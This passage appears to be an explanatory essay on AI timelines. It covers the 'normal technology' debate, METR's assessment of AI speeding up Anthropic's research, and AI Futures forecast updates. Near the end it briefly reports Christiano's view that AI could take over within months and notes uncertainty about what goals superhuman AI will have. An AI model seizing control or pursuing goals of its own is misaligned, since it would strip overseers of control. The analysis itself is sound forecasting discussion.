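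Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument in *AI as Normal Technology* separates stages that people often confuse. In slides for a talk, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of an invention and a code editor that uses one as an example of a product. Early adoption comes when individuals build simple apps with the technology, and adaptation comes later, when people reorganise what they do around it. Each stage has its own speed. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned whole buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous, with adoption decades behind what the technology can do. They also distrust benchmarks, because passing an exam for lawyers shows little about whether a program can do a lawyer's job.

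The events of 2025 and 2026 support parts of both forecasts. Personal assistants that could use a computer existed in 2025 but found few users, as the argument about slow diffusion implies and as AI 2027 also predicted. Revenue fits that argument less well. Anthropic's had grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to the AI Futures team, so customers did not take decades to start paying for AI. But a company can buy a coding tool quickly, and the slowest stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's account is changing how the company works.

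*AI 2027* depends on what happens inside one AI company much more than on the wider economy. Such a company can use a new model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers, regulators or hospitals. Slow adoption elsewhere would not stop a feedback loop inside the company, although slow experiments might. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection. It accepts that effects may come gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

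In a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, members of the two camps agreed on a good deal. They expected AI to behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and thought that AI that capable, if it came soon, would not be normal. They therefore disagree mainly about whether such AI is close, which makes evidence from inside the companies especially valuable.

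### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The AI companies' own reports suggest that it is. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

People's impressions of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In a randomised trial by METR in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Tools have improved a great deal since then, and a later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. In an Anthropic survey in April 2026, the average estimate of the gain was fourfold.

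METR's time horizons avoid this problem, but the tasks used to measure them have become too easy for the best systems. In May 2026 METR said that it could not reliably measure horizons above sixteen hours. So just when it would matter most, nobody can use the series to check whether the doubling time is getting shorter.

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November after eleven weeks inside the company with access to test scores, training data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes mainly from an index of many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October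 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on these figures AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

METR's estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees thought the newest model made them up to twelve times as fast.

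Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers. The part about unreleased models matters most. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a detailed newsletter on AI, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in the spring of 2026 and no lasting change of pace. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule out this reading. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's loop.)

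Even if the estimate of a doubling is right, it does not establish an intelligence explosion, which requires a growth rate that keeps rising. The trend in METR's data became about twice as steep around October 2025, which could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a single step up to a new constant rate. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic's staff still used AI mainly as an assistant, so the company had not yet reached the case Good described.

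Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the benchmarks are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses new data on how OpenAI and Google employees work with AI. He finds that in real research it can handle only much shorter tasks than METR's chart or *AI 2027* implies, and that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than either had projected. He attributes this to benchmarks needing tasks that a computer can mark, which are tidier than real work.

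The AI Futures team had foreseen some of this gap. They expected that a system with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks might have a horizon of only about four months on messy real ones. A constant gap delays the forecast slightly, but a widening one, as Naam reports, would undermine it. His findings and METR's can both be correct, because he used hardly any data from Anthropic, METR studied only Anthropic, and they measured different things. A model may improve twice as fast on well-defined problems while the messy parts of research still slow its users down.

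### How far apart the dates are

The AI Futures team has changed its own dates a great deal, moving them later during 2025. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would give up all its human programmers to keep. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028.

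In August the team introduced a simpler calculation. They defined *u* as how many times as fast AI makes programmers, and assumed that *u* − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought *u* was about 2, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. On those assumptions, *u* − 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.2, it would take almost seven doublings, and the date would be about a year later.

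One reader questioned whether even a very large speed-up would mean that a company could dismiss its programmers, since people would still have to do any essential task that AI could not do at all. Two other methods, based on time horizons and revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

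METR's report then changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's own rule that algorithms supply half of progress suggests a smaller lead, because an overall speed-up of 1.7 then needs an algorithmic multiplier of 2.4, which OpenBrain reaches around January 2027. Either way, progress that had been behind the scenario was now ahead of it by this measure.

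Everyone on the team now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The team also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all office work would arrive before 2028.

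The speed of this change is a reason for caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. To update it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and found a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But a model whose forecast was so far off may be wrong in other ways, and this procedure relies entirely on its least likely results. The team reached no firm conclusion about why the model had failed. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and several of these also used Anthropic's figures.

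Others read the same report differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half and feared that some people were overreacting. He also reports that Paul Christiano, long the main defender of a gradual takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. If so, Christiano's economic test would give little warning, since output has not yet doubled within a four-year period.

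These people all follow the subject closely and know one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The wider profession has given much later dates. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same world, but the difference in wording produced a gap of 69 years. The survey predates most of the progress described here, so its dates are probably too late, but forecasts still differ in how they define the milestone. An automated coder, a superhuman researcher and a machine that can do any job are separate milestones, and a forecaster can expect the first in 2027 and the last decades later without contradiction.

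AI is hard to predict even a year ahead. The State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions each year, counted 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses between 2018 and 2025. Anthropic had trouble over an even shorter period. Its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when AI doubles the pace of its research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August the company did not believe it had reached this point. By early November it was warning investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

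It may never be possible to score the newest forecasts fairly. Since August, the AI Futures team has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. The team also wants companies to pause, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace across the industry. If companies slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, the forecasters can say that their condition was not met, as von Foerster's defenders did. Critics would then need other evidence, such as how much AI was helping just before the slowdown.

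### Is the Singularity an outdated idea?

AI forecasters now speak mostly of automated coders and recursive self-improvement, and the word "Singularity" can sound like a term from the 1990s. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, still used it in June 2025 in his essay "The Gentle Singularity", which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

Altman then described a gradual change in which wonders become routine and people soon expect more. He predicted that systems capable of original insights would probably arrive in 2026 and robots able to work in the real world might follow in 2027. He expected the 2030s to be wildly different from any earlier time, though people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He added, as Kelly had in 2006, that exponential progress always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back.

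Altman's image of an event horizon fits the physics in one respect, since a traveller who falls into a black hole notices nothing special at the horizon. But this also makes his claim impossible to check. No measurement in June 2025 could have shown that humanity had crossed the line, and he named no event that would prove him wrong. He cannot have meant a limit on prediction, because he forecast life on the far side in some detail. At most, "past the event horizon" means that nobody can now turn back, which is a claim about politics and competition. His essay does contain forecasts about 2026 and 2027, but they would be just as clear without the image.

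Lifland and colleagues use the word more precisely. Their "software-only singularity" is Good's intelligence explosion driven by software alone, through a mechanism that researchers can measure, and it will either happen or not. Vinge's forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive by 2030 is also still open, and many informed people now take it more seriously than they did when he made it. These ideas don't seem outdated, since companies have begun to write them into safety policies and investor documents.

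Dated milestones are a clear improvement on the older language, but they are less objective than they look, and the public may be unable to verify even those with precise definitions. A company is unlikely to dismiss its whole research staff to test whether it has a superhuman researcher, so someone will have to judge what the company would prefer to do. Anthropic's threshold is a number, but METR needed eleven weeks of privileged access to estimate it and still could not publish most of its reasons.

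The milestones also replace only part of Vinge's idea. They cover when superhuman machines will arrive and how fast those machines will improve, and forecasters can be scored on both. They do not cover what goals the machines will have, and AI 2027, the most detailed scenario yet written, gives its best guess about those goals at most a 20 percent chance of being right.
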